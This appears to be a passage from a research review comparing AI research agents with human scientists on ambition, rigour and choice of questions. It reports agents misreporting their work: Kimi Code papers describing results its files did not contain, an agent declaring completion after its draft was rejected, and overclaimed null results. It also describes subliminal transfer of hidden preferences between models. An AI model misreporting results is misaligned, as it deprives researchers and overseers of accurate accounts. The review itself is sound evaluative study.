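The fourth study, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (Si, Chu and colleagues, 2026), used the most selective baseline, 152 papers that ICLR had chosen as orals in 2026. (Shengyun Si, the first author, is not the Si who led the 2024 experiment with human writers.) The study tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training data ended before the papers came out. The agent had no internet access. For each paper, it received summaries of the earlier papers and a broad direction such as "LLM Reasoning", and could propose any number of ideas.

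Using a framework they call AutoHRS, the researchers turned each human idea into a checklist covering its problem, research gap, motivation and method. A language model then checked whether the agent's idea contained each item, giving 1 for yes, 0.5 for partly and 0 for no. The average score was 0.15 across all the agent's ideas and 0.29 for the best idea per paper. The researchers picked the best idea afterwards by its score against the human paper, so an agent choosing for itself would probably have scored lower.

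As in the comparison with whole communities, the agent matched the papers' problems more closely than their methods. Its best ideas fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem but only 12% of those about the method. Scores rose as the researchers gave the agent narrower directions. Scores also varied by type of paper, from 0.49 for empirical analyses to 0.18 for new benchmarks, though each group contained only 20 papers.

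No human researchers tried to guess the oral papers' ideas from the same summaries, so it is unclear whether 0.29 is low. People in a field rarely match one another, which suggests that skilled researchers would miss many of the items too. To check the scores against human judgement, three annotators rated only 20 examples. The checklist scores had a correlation of 0.70 with their ratings, but this probably overstates the agreement, because the researchers chose the weights for the four parts to make the correlation as high as possible.

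A more basic problem is that the score measures resemblance to oral papers, as in the earlier test with NeurIPS orals, so an incremental idea and a brilliant one unrelated to those papers would both score near zero.

How the agent built its ideas is more relevant. Si and colleagues examined 20 cases by hand and found that 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the supplied papers, while none of the human ideas did. GPT-6 Astra then found the same pattern in 78.4% of the agent's ideas across the full set. Language models tend to connect separate work, and these results show the same tendency in a working agent.

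That comparison includes only 20 human ideas, and reviewers may be less likely to choose a paper for an oral if it plainly combines earlier work. But the choice of orals is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Chen and colleagues used accepted conference papers of all ranks, and only 6.6% of the machine learning papers were mainly syntheses.

### What the four studies have in common

The studies all found that agents and language models, when given literature that people also used, propose a different mix of ideas from the one people publish. Not all of the studies measured whether that mix is more incremental, and they tested different senses of "incremental".

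| Sense of "incremental" | Studies that test it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Question | *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*; Zhong and colleagues | Few agent ideas had new questions, but there is no human figure; agents choosing freely covered far fewer tasks than people |
| Combination | Chen and colleagues; Si and colleagues | Agents and models combined earlier work much more often than people |
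| Distance | *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* | Agents stayed closer to their starting papers, but the comparison favoured people |
| Range | *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*; Chen and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues | Agents' and models' ideas were less varied than human papers |
| Effect | None | Nobody carried out the proposals |
| Importance | *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*; Zhong and colleagues | Similar papers had fewer citations; experts rated contribution lower on average, but higher for one model |

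The strongest evidence is that agents' proposals are less varied than human papers. Three studies found this using text embeddings, category labels and part-by-part comparison, so the result doesn't depend on a single method. The evidence on combining earlier work is also fairly strong, but whether a combination is incremental varies from case to case. The evidence that agents' individual ideas depart less from earlier work than human ideas do is much weaker, because it depends heavily on which human papers and starting papers a study uses.

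None of the studies matched agents and people on the time they had, the number of ideas they considered or how they chose among them. Each also compared an agent's initial proposal with a finished human paper. A human team may begin with an obvious combination of two papers, find that it fails, and publish the surprising reason why. The paper would look original, even though the team's first proposal might have looked much like an agent's.

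A direct test would give human researchers the same five papers as the agents, ask for a proposal within a few days, and score both sets of proposals in the same way. None of the four studies offered a choice between a safer project and a more important one, so none can show that agents seek out tractable projects.

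## Finished agent papers compared with workshop and conference papers

It is fairer to compare people's published papers with an agent's finished papers than with its proposals, because the ideas in finished papers have also been through experiments. But a finished paper's score reflects its writing, experiments and results as well as its idea. The people who run an agent also often choose which of its papers to show others.

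### One workshop paper out of three

The AI Scientist's success at an ICLR 2025 workshop followed several rounds of such choices. The workshop asked for negative results and unexpected findings in deep learning. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe giving the agent this theme and getting about twenty ideas on core machine learning topics. They then changed the instructions to favour practical areas such as agriculture and public health, and got about twenty more. From these they picked three that suited the theme and seemed interesting. The agent carried out each idea several times from different random starting points. They submitted the best manuscript for each idea, and nobody edited the code, results or text.

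The workshop reviewed 43 papers. Its reviewers knew that some might come from an AI, but not which. They gave one of the agent's three manuscripts scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which placed it in roughly the top 45% and above the bar for acceptance. The other two fell below it. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so three average human submissions would usually have done better. But if each had an independent 70% chance of acceptance, at most one would be accepted about 22% of the time, so three papers are too few to show that the agent's work was worse than people's.

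The successful manuscript used a modest method, adding a training penalty that discouraged large changes between a network's representations of consecutive symbols. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it made little difference and sometimes made performance worse. The original plan included tests on translation and other real tasks, but the paper covered only artificial arithmetic expressions. When Yamada and colleagues checked the code, they found about 57% overlap between the training and test data.

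The workshop was about disappointing results, so the paper's idea did not have to work. The reviewers praised the clear account of the failure but wanted a better reason to expect the penalty to help. The team judged that none of the three manuscripts was good enough for the main conference.

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, the team's 2026 paper in *Nature*, lists three criteria for the human selection: whether the idea fitted the workshop, whether the code ran and did what the idea required, and whether the formatting was correct. The 2025 account also mentions potential interest and scientific quality. The difference matters because choosing ideas for their interest takes research taste, which isn't needed to check that code runs.

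The *Nature* paper also argues that the selection mainly saved money, since the agent would have produced the same three papers anyway, along with others. That is true, but the others would probably have been weaker. The team wanted to know whether the agent could produce at least one acceptable paper and did not try to measure how often it would.

### Five papers that nobody selected

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reported every paper from five consecutive runs of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The agent's instructions set only a broad area, societal problems that open data could help to study, and told it to start from recent technologies. In each run, it wrote 15 to 17 candidate questions and picked one. It had 12 hours per run to choose its question, do the study on a laptop and draft a paper. Other models criticised its shortlist and its draft,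 but no person gave it research advice.

The selection rule favoured ambitious questions. The agent scored each candidate and chose the one with the highest total for impact, novelty, non-obviousness, generality and unpredictability. The total did not include feasibility, but the agent had to narrow any question that scored very low on it. In earlier checks, the agent dropped questions if it could not get the technology or find public data to test the answer. In one run it dropped its second-highest-scoring question, about whether sound-separation software preserves faint bird calls, because the software was not available.

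The agent's final questions included whether yearly satellite data can detect changes in tree cover and how to choose training points so that a map recovers small wetlands. Four of the five papers used the same kind of satellite data, and two used the same inventory of US wetlands. None was about AI, so they are evidence of how an agent chooses questions, but not of its choices within machine learning.

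Two AI reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, each read every final paper twice.

| Rating of the five papers | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness, out of 5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty, out of 5 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality, out of 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| Overall, out of 10 | 5.4 | 4.1 |
| Good enough for a workshop | Yes in all 10 reviews | Yes in 3, borderline in 7 |
| Good enough for a main conference | Borderline in 4, no in 6 | No in all 10 |

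In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer also judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design. This suggests that the projects were safe, even though the selection rule rewarded unpredictability. However, Fujimura did not have the same reviewers rate human papers and describes their ratings as uncalibrated, so a typical human workshop paper might also score 2 or 3 for novelty.

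### 202 agent studies and 202 preprints

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 preprint from the company alphaXiv and many universities, is the largest comparison of finished work so far. For twelve weeks, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents, about two-thirds of them on Claude models (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026). The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work and talked in chat rooms they had set up themselves. Human operators provided the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The subjects ranged from machine learning to solar physics and checks of medical studies, according to Blizovsky (2026) on the Israeli science site Hayadan.

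The researchers compared 202 of the agents' studies with 202 human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts on a 10-point scale, without seeing who had written them.

| Quality | Agents' average minus people's |
|---|---|
| Claim calibration (whether claims fit the evidence) | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
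| Novelty | −0.39 |

The preprints come from the same months, so both sides could respond to the same recent work, but they may still have had different amounts of time and money. The operators also supplied the topics, so the novelty scores partly reflect human choices on both sides.

The agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human preprints overall. If much of the first laboratory's work repeated earlier experiments, that may also have lowered the agents' average for novelty.

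The judges are a bigger problem. The two Gemini judges had only the text of the papers. The study tested 21 set-ups in which a model judged papers from the text alone, and every one failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), which draws on the survey of scientists by Bao and colleagues, reports that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with experts about research ideas. In that survey, two models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than scientists' own. If the Gemini judges have the same tendency, the real gap in novelty is larger than 0.39 points.

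### Continual learning

The study's other comparison found a much larger difference. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning with 166 papers on the same subject that major machine learning and language conferences accepted in 2025 and 2026. Continual learning, the subject the agents studied most, is the problem of teaching a model new tasks without making it lose what it learned earlier.

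| Share of papers | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method tested | 11% | 76% |

This gap looks so much larger partly because of the human baseline. The conference papers had passed review, while the preprints had not necessarily done so. A paper with nothing new in any of these respects has little chance at a major conference, so the figure for people is bound to be high.

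An AI judge that gives most papers similar scores will report a small gap even when the papers differ a lot. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* found that human reviewers' average scores for accepted and rejected ICLR papers were 1.52 points apart, while an automated reviewer's average scores for the same papers were only 0.25 points apart. We don't know whether the Gemini judges compress differences as much, but if they do, a gap of 0.39 points could reflect a substantial difference.

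Conference selection probably can't explain the whole gap in continual learning. Suppose that the conferences accepted 32% of submissions, as ICLR did in 2025, and that none of the rejected papers introduced anything new. The share of all human submissions with something new would then be

$$0.32 \times 0.90 = 0.29$$

That figure is still higher than the agents' 20%, and it is surely too low, because many rejected papers contain new methods. But the calculation leaves out projects that people abandoned before submitting, while an agent might write up a study that a person would have dropped.

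Most of the agents' experiments were also limited to open language models with at most 14 billion parameters, so that others could check every result by running the code. The limit ruled out questions that arise only in larger models, and the human authors may have had more computing power. But introducing a new metric or problem setting does not require a large model, so the limit is unlikely to explain why so few agent studies did so.

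Maier also reports that when agents and people asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. This suggests that part of the difference arose after they chose the question, perhaps because the agents stopped sooner.

### Diagnoses and null results

In most of their continual learning studies, the agents identified a problem in a test environment they had built, but did not propose a solution. Across all subjects, only 22.6% of the agents' studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Agents received the same credit for negative results as for positive ones, and cited both equally often.

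An agent that shows why a method fails offers no improvement, but it may have corrected a mistaken belief. This differs from the incremental work people usually complain about, in which a researcher adjusts a known method until its benchmark score rises by half a point, and it could matter more. A null result also doesn't show that the agent chose a safe project, since bold hypotheses often turn out to be wrong.

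When only positive results earn credit, an agent has a reason to test ideas that will probably work. Equal credit for clear null results lets it test an unlikely idea without losing anything, but gives it less reason to go on from diagnosing a problem to solving it. The agents' record fits the incentives under equal credit, though the study did not test whether the credit rule caused it.

Many of the null results were also weaker than they appeared. Of 552 abstracts that reported a null result, 68% treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect, but a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

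Agents did not always explore more widely when they could see other agents' work. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores gathered around an early leader. Zhong and colleagues found that agents covered more tasks when they had assigned topics and could read earlier proposals. The two results are compatible because proposals show an agent what others have already tried, while scores show it what has succeeded.

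### FARS and human conference submissions

FARS, a system from the company Analemma, produced another large set of papers that nobody selected for quality. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that its first public run produced 166 papers on 67 AI topics, including weak papers and negative results.

FARS started from nine suggested topics and could leave them, but other rules favoured tractable projects. Experiments had to run without people labelling data and stay within a fixed computing budget. Each approved proposal centred on a single, well-defined hypothesis. Tang and colleagues wanted focused contributions rather than polished conference papers, and they consider narrow findings valuable if they are well motivated and others can check them. A narrow FARS paper may therefore be what its designers intended.

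Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. They found some strong work but often criticised narrow experiments, weak methods and problems with integrity. Narrow experiments are a different fault from an unambitious question, since an agent can test a bold claim on one small dataset. The reviews covered only FARS papers, so they don't show how the same reviewers would have judged human papers.

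*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* compares agent papers with human ones using the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a program that scores manuscripts on ICLR's scale. Researchers at Cornell ran it on 102 FARS papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025. They also ran it on papers from three general coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, which had carried out whole projects in 13 areas of computer science with light guidance. The program gives no accept-or-reject decision, so the researchers read each review and decided whether it favoured acceptance.

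| Papers | Number | Average automated score | Reviews favouring acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, accepted by ICLR 2025 | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| Human, rejected by ICLR 2025 | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

The FARS papers scored lower on average than the rejected human papers, and only one of the 102 reached a score of 6. Claude Code's papers scored higher on average than the rejected human papers, but fewer of their reviews favoured acceptance.

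### What acceptance and scores say about ambition

Acceptance shows that a few reviewers found a paper good enough for a particular meeting. Conference reviewing is noisy, and neither workshops nor conferences require a paper to be ambitious. Reviewers can accept a careful study of a small question and reject a bold project because of a flawed experiment. A rejected agent paper may have been too timid, too ambitious for its evidence, or badly written.

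Automated scores are a step further removed, because their designers usually test them against conference decisions. The *Nature* paper's Automated Reviewer accepted 83% of the papers that ICLR accepted in 2025, but also 52% of those it rejected. The Stanford reviewer was about as lenient. With ICLR's acceptance rate of 32%, a favourable Stanford review raises the chance that ICLR accepted a human submission only from 32% to

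$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.76}{0.32 \times 0.76 + 0.68 \times 0.52} = 41\%$$

So although *ScientistTwo* (2026) reports that 72.1% of its system's papers met the Stanford reviewer's standard for acceptance, a conference might not accept most of them. The *Nature* paper's finding that the AI Scientist's scores rose steadily with newer language models calls for the same caution. The papers probably did improve, but the scores can't show whether the agent chose bolder questions or investigated similar ones better.

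Other automated reviewers are more accurate. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested whether such systems could pick the better of two human papers, as measured by signals such as citations and acceptance. The best system picked correctly 83.0% of the time. But even a system that predicted acceptance perfectly would only reproduce the conference's judgement.

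Automated reviewers may also be too generous to the kind of paper agents often write. The Cornell researchers noticed that theirs gave credit for honesty about negative results, which they thought human reviewers would not count as a strength. Scores also fell when reviewing agents could inspect the code and logs, by 0.42 points for Codex and about 0.85 for each of the other two. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers from the three coding agents met the standard of a leading conference. But they mainly checked the papers for integrity and deliberately left novelty aside, so their verdict is little evidence of how ambitious the papers were.

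The three agents differed sharply in ambition and reliability. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, 13.2 per project, and presented 79% of its papers as new methods. But 82% of its papers had too little experimental evidence, and 77% described results or methods that did not match the agent's own files. Only 5% of Codex's papers had such mismatches. Codex planned 5.7 experiments per project, and 87% of its papers were empirical studies, many of them openly described as pilots. Counting papers that introduce a new method would make Kimi Code look the least incremental of the three, but many of those papers described results its experiments had not produced.

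## Whether agents turn to easier questions during a project

To see whether agents turn to easier questions as they work, researchers must know which question an agent began with and follow the project from there. Two studies from 2026 did this with questions from human papers. Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation, using papers that were not yet public and asking the papers' authors to grade the agent's attempt. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used published papers and counted how many of the papers' findings a group of agents could rediscover. Neither study had people repeat the work under the agents' conditions.

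### Two shadow evaluations

One of the two shadow evaluations was the project on distribution shift in tabular data, in which the agent gave up on six approaches and then argued that no approach could work. In the other, the human researchers wanted to know whether a language model's personality breaks down into separate traits that people can measure and adjust by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They asked the agent for a method, evidence on whether traits can be combined, and a test on a behaviour the training had not targeted.

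In both projects the agent tried its most ambitious hypothesis first, and its opening ideas resembled the authors' own early ones. In the personality project, the agent aimed to show that adjusting a trait would also change untrained behaviour, but it dropped this aim after an early test found no effect. It had planned about 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after five hours it had tried one method, seen some positive results and disregarded the other two. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and Kirgis and colleagues saw neither fundamentally change its approach afterwards.

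The researchers had tried to prevent this. In pilot runs the agents had settled on an approach too early, so the researchers barred them from starting the paper in the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient. Another agent reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. The research agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. David Africa, an author of the human-written paper on personalities, noticed that each time the agent gave up an idea, its next one was more limited and duller.

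Africa and Viet Nguyen, an author of the tabular paper, then graded the results on a NeurIPS review form.

| Criterion | Personality project | Tabular project |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

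A lack of ambition explains only part of these scores. The personality paper scored highest on originality, and Africa objected more to its hand-picked traits, small datasets and confusing experiments. Nguyen mainly objected that the agent had tested a few signals and concluded that no signal could work, but also wrote that, from experience, those signals do fail. So the agent was probably right to abandon them, but it treated their failure as settling the question when it still had days to look for others.

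The personality agent also took one risk late in the project. When Kirgis and colleagues extended the deadline by a day, it spent nine hours on three processors testing a new method, which failed.

The graders had co-authored the evaluation, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that an AI had written the papers. These are good reasons to treat the exact scores with caution. The early changes of plan are better established because they appear in the agents' logs. But there were only two projects, both run on the same model.

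### Six days against several months

The human authors worked on their papers for months and used far more processor time than the agents. To narrow the gap, Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent only one question from the human paper and based the computing budget on the human authors' estimates of what that question required. Kirgis and colleagues doubt more time would have changed the outcome, since the agents left so much of their budgets unspent. The personality agent used just over a third of its $3,000 of model credit, and the tabular agent used about 40%. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer rejected the draft again.

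A repeat of the tabular project weakens this argument a little, because its agent, unlike the first two, may have needed a bigger budget. The agent, Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses. By the time it began larger tests of a candidate solution, it had used more than half its credit, and it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. Its experiments were again too small and it again reported a negative finding, although it did test its ideas on data with a naturally occurring shift.

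No human team received the same question with the same limits of six days and $3,000. A doctoral student one week into a project might also have nothing but several failed ideas, but would rarely have to hand in a paper then. Kirgis and colleagues think a human researcher would have recognised the dead end sooner and started again while there was time. That is plausible, but they did not observe it.

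The agents could have started again by creating helper agents that knew nothing of the failed approaches. They routinely used helpers for other work, but rarely for a fresh start. Some experts think the control program was too loose and that a stricter one would solve part of the problem, according to 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news report. Kirgis and colleagues had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the program after the pilot runs. Claude made sweeping changes based on a single example, and none seemed to fix the basic problems.

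### Station and the streetlight effect

Du and Chung tested a stricter arrangement in Station, an environment where six agents work on one question. Three agents run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Claude Opus 4.8 and one on GPT-5.5. The agents choose their own directions, run experiments through a coding assistant, publish papers in a shared archive and message each other.

For each of three tasks, Du and Chung took the question and experimental materials from a different ICLR oral paper, withheld the paper's findings and turned off internet access. The first question was whether a program that had learned a box-pushing game by trial and error plans. The second was whether a language model's outputs follow a small number of underlying patterns. The third was how recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, remember and forget.

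Before any runs began, the researchers divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 smaller ones. A language model later checked which of these the agents' final reports stated and supported with evidence. One of the box-pushing paper's authors made 66 of the same judgements without seeing the model's answers, and 64 matched.

| Findings recovered | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist, three models |
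|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a box-pushing game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Patterns in language model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Codex Multiagent-v2 is an OpenAI system in which one agent assigns work to others. Du and Chung ran it and the AI Scientist until the two systems' experiments had taken at least roughly as long as Station's.

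Du and Chung attribute many of the missing findings to the streetlight effect, which means studying what is easy instead of what matters more. The name comes from a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. In open-ended research, an agent has no score to show whether an early result is valuable, so it has to judge for itself. It may then pick an easy question and argue that the question is important.

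The findings that Station's agents recovered fit this account. In the box-pushing task, they recovered 99% of the findings about detecting plans inside the network, but only 61% of those about altering the plans to change the program's behaviour. In the language model task, they recovered every finding about the basic patterns, but only 19% of those about using the patterns to predict or generate text. In the third task, the agents often tried to improve the networks' memory scores, which gave them clear feedback. But the human paper explained how the networks forget, and the agents recovered few of its findings about abrupt forgetting.

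Difficulty could produce the same pattern, because later findings build on earlier ones and would be rarer even if every agent pursued them. Du and Chung also read the research records, which helps to separate the two explanations. In the language model task, the rival systems mostly kept describing the basic pattern and did not ask what followed from it. In the box-pushing task, the rivals chose unsuitable things to look for at the start, which held back all their later work. This early mistake does not show that they preferred easy questions.

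The human papers also score 100% automatically, because the test consists of their own findings. A second human team with the same question would surely miss some of them. The agents may also have had an advantage in the box-pushing task, since that paper came out in April 2025 and some of the models may have been trained on it. Du and Chung reply that models could not recover most of the findings when asked directly.

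### Making agents persist

To keep agents from changing direction too soon, Station requires each one to write a research proposal and commit to it for at least 60 of the run's 300 rounds. One agent serves as supervisor and refuses almost every request to change direction sooner, but may not suggest directions itself. Every 50 rounds, each agent must also pause for a review of its work, which GPT-5.5 writes in the role of an outside human expert.

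When Du and Chung removed both rules, recovery in the box-pushing task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The drop was especially large for findings about altering the program's plans, which required agents to build on what they had already found. This is the best experimental evidence that agents without such rules abandon work that would have produced findings. However, it comes from three runs of one task and cannot show which of the two rules helped.

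The study's other measures of persistence add little evidence. Agents spent an average of 67.0 rounds on one direction with the rules and 55.5 without them, but a 60-round minimum would raise the average whatever the agents preferred. Agents deepened or checked their existing work after 71.7% of the reviews, which is unsurprising because the supervisor blocked nearly every alternative.

Even without the rules, Station recovered far more of the box-pushing findings than its rivals, so most of its lead must come from something else, perhaps the mixture of models or the way they shared their work. Longer runs also made little difference, as Station had recovered an average of 61.2% of the findings after 100 rounds and 62.7% after 300.

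To check whether the agents had spent the remaining rounds on worthwhile questions that the human papers did not cover, Du and Chung asked an author of the box-pushing paper to rate the 24 research proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 18 of them (75%) a score of 1 or 2 out of 5, and commented that they focused on minor details that would reveal little about the main question.

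This is fairly direct evidence that agents spend effort on unimportant questions, but it probably makes their choices look worse than they were. The study excluded proposals that overlapped with an oral paper, which removed many that an expert would have liked. The author rated no human proposals for comparison, and one person's ratings may reflect personal interests. Chung is also an author of the box-pushing paper, and the study does not identify which author did the rating.

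In another task, the agents moved towards deeper questions. Du and Chung asked them to investigate subliminal learning, in which one language model passes on a preference, such as a liking for cats, to another through unrelated training data. The second model learns by adjusting a small add-on to its weights. The agents found that it stopped picking up the preference when this add-on was too large. They then traced the transfer to a few directions in the model's early layers and restored it by training only those layers. In a later check, this raised the second model's preference for cats from about 4% to 30%.

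The researchers picked these results by hand from a single run, so they show what Station's agents can do but not how often. Du and Chung also note a later analysis in which the starting observation disappeared with enough data and training settings suited to each add-on size.

### Experiments on a fixed problem

Agents do much better when the problem is fixed. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave 24 human experts and 20 language models the same eight machine learning problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. At least two experts worked on each problem. Of the studies in this section, theirs gave people and models the most similar computing resources.

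The person or model being tested proposes an experiment, and a separate coding agent carries it out and reports the result. The coding agent is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the test does not reward programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI processor, within a total of 120 hours. The experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They were paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

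Jaffe and Sherburn measure how quickly each side reaches a given score. They take the final score s of whichever did worse and calculate

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{processor hours for the expert to reach } s}{\text{processor hours for the model to reach } s}$$

If an expert uses all 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the multiplier is 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 and cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so its advantage could be slight or very large. The newest models' multipliers are partly indirect, because Jaffe and Sherburn compare these models with Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert the result.

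The human baseline is the best expert attempt at each problem, while the model's figure averages six attempts. This favours the people, which makes the model's lead more convincing. However, the multiplier measures speed, and the quality of models' final results has improved more slowly. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while final scores relative to the experts have doubled about every 14.6 months.

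### Why good experiments do not imply good questions

Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing interesting problems in their definition of research taste, but TasteVal tests only the design and interpretation of experiments. The task writers chose the problems in advance, selecting ones that resemble work at leading AI companies. They also made sure that an expert could make real progress within 40 hours and gave each problem a numerical score.

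That score also makes the remaining decisions easier. After each experiment, a model can see whether its result improved and adjust the next one. Someone choosing a research question may not learn for years whether it mattered. A model would gain nothing in TasteVal by turning to an easier question, because the score measures progress on the original one. A model could therefore outperform every expert on these eight problems and still choose a trivial question if it could pick its own.

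The result does suggest that agents may turn to easier questions for reasons other than weak experimental skill. When the target is fixed and the feedback is clear, the best model, Opus 5.5, designs a series of experiments at least as efficiently as experts do. But both shadow evaluations used an older model, Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 might also have handled those projects better, and no one has reported testing it on them.

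Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is separate from TasteVal, comes closer to testing the choice of problem. In it, a model judges which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers' verdict 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The benchmark includes only pairs on which researchers felt strongly after discussing their disagreements, so they would probably agree with each other less often on closer calls.

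Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, showed 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist James Snyder, then asked each model to propose studies of American politics. Doctoral candidates and language models compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers, without knowing which were which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

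Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on design, but most did not beat them on questions. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the SnyderBench test, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on design, but no OpenAI model won more than half on questions. Only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat Snyder's papers on questions.

The human baseline may explain some of this split. Highly cited papers tend to ask questions that other researchers found important, so the models' questions were compared with an unusually strong set. Some of the papers were also decades old, and methods have improved since then, which would make their designs easier to beat. The human graders also did not agree consistently about which questions were better, so Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in their field is a clear enough target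 for a model.

### Epoch AI's own work

The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, from designing graphics to planning research projects. These tasks have no automatic score, and Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

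In November, Hong (2026) reported results for six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the employee standard on any task, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

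Relying on a first attempt resembles what happened in the shadow evaluations, and Hong found it in models released months later. But it is different from preferring easy questions, because a model can make one careless attempt at a hard question. The tasks are also only partly research, and they come from a single organisation whose staff know exactly what they want.

### Where people worked under the same conditions

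| Study | What the human side did | Same conditions as the agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | Wrote the original papers over several months | No |
| Du and Chung | Wrote the oral papers whose findings made up the test | No |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Worked on the same problems | Yes: same computing budget, time limit and coding agent |
| Hall and Myers | Published the papers used for comparison | No |
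| Hong | Set the standard for acceptable work | No |

The two studies that followed agents through open-ended projects provide good evidence that agents narrow their aims early and often stop before the harder findings. They can't show that agents do this more than people, because they have no record of people attempting the same projects under similar limits. The one study that observed people under the same conditions as agents gave them no chance to move to an easier question.

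The human papers can't fill this gap. The personality and tabular papers began with ideas much like the agents', and the researchers presumably gave some of them up too. The evaluation doesn't show how soon they did so or how much less ambitious their next ideas were.

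## Whether small improvements add up to progress in machine learning

The usual case for incremental work in machine learning rests on multiplication. Suppose a laboratory finds thirty changes to its training program, and each cuts training time by 5%. Nobody would call any of them a breakthrough, but together they make training about 4.7 times faster:

$$\frac{1}{0.95^{30}} \approx 4.7$$

The total gain depends heavily on how many of the changes are real improvements. Two runs of the same program end with slightly different results if they start from different random numbers, so a small difference is easy to mistake for an improvement. If only ten of the thirty changes work and the rest do nothing, training becomes about 1.7 times faster. If each of the other twenty also slows training by 1%, training becomes only about 1.4 times faster.

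Even real gains may not multiply, because two changes can solve the same problem. If two techniques both keep training stable, a laboratory that already uses one may gain little from adding the other.

Gains can also change with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, but 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. Other changes may help only small models. An improvement can therefore look smaller or larger in a small experiment than it would be in a large model.

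### The NanoGPT speedrun

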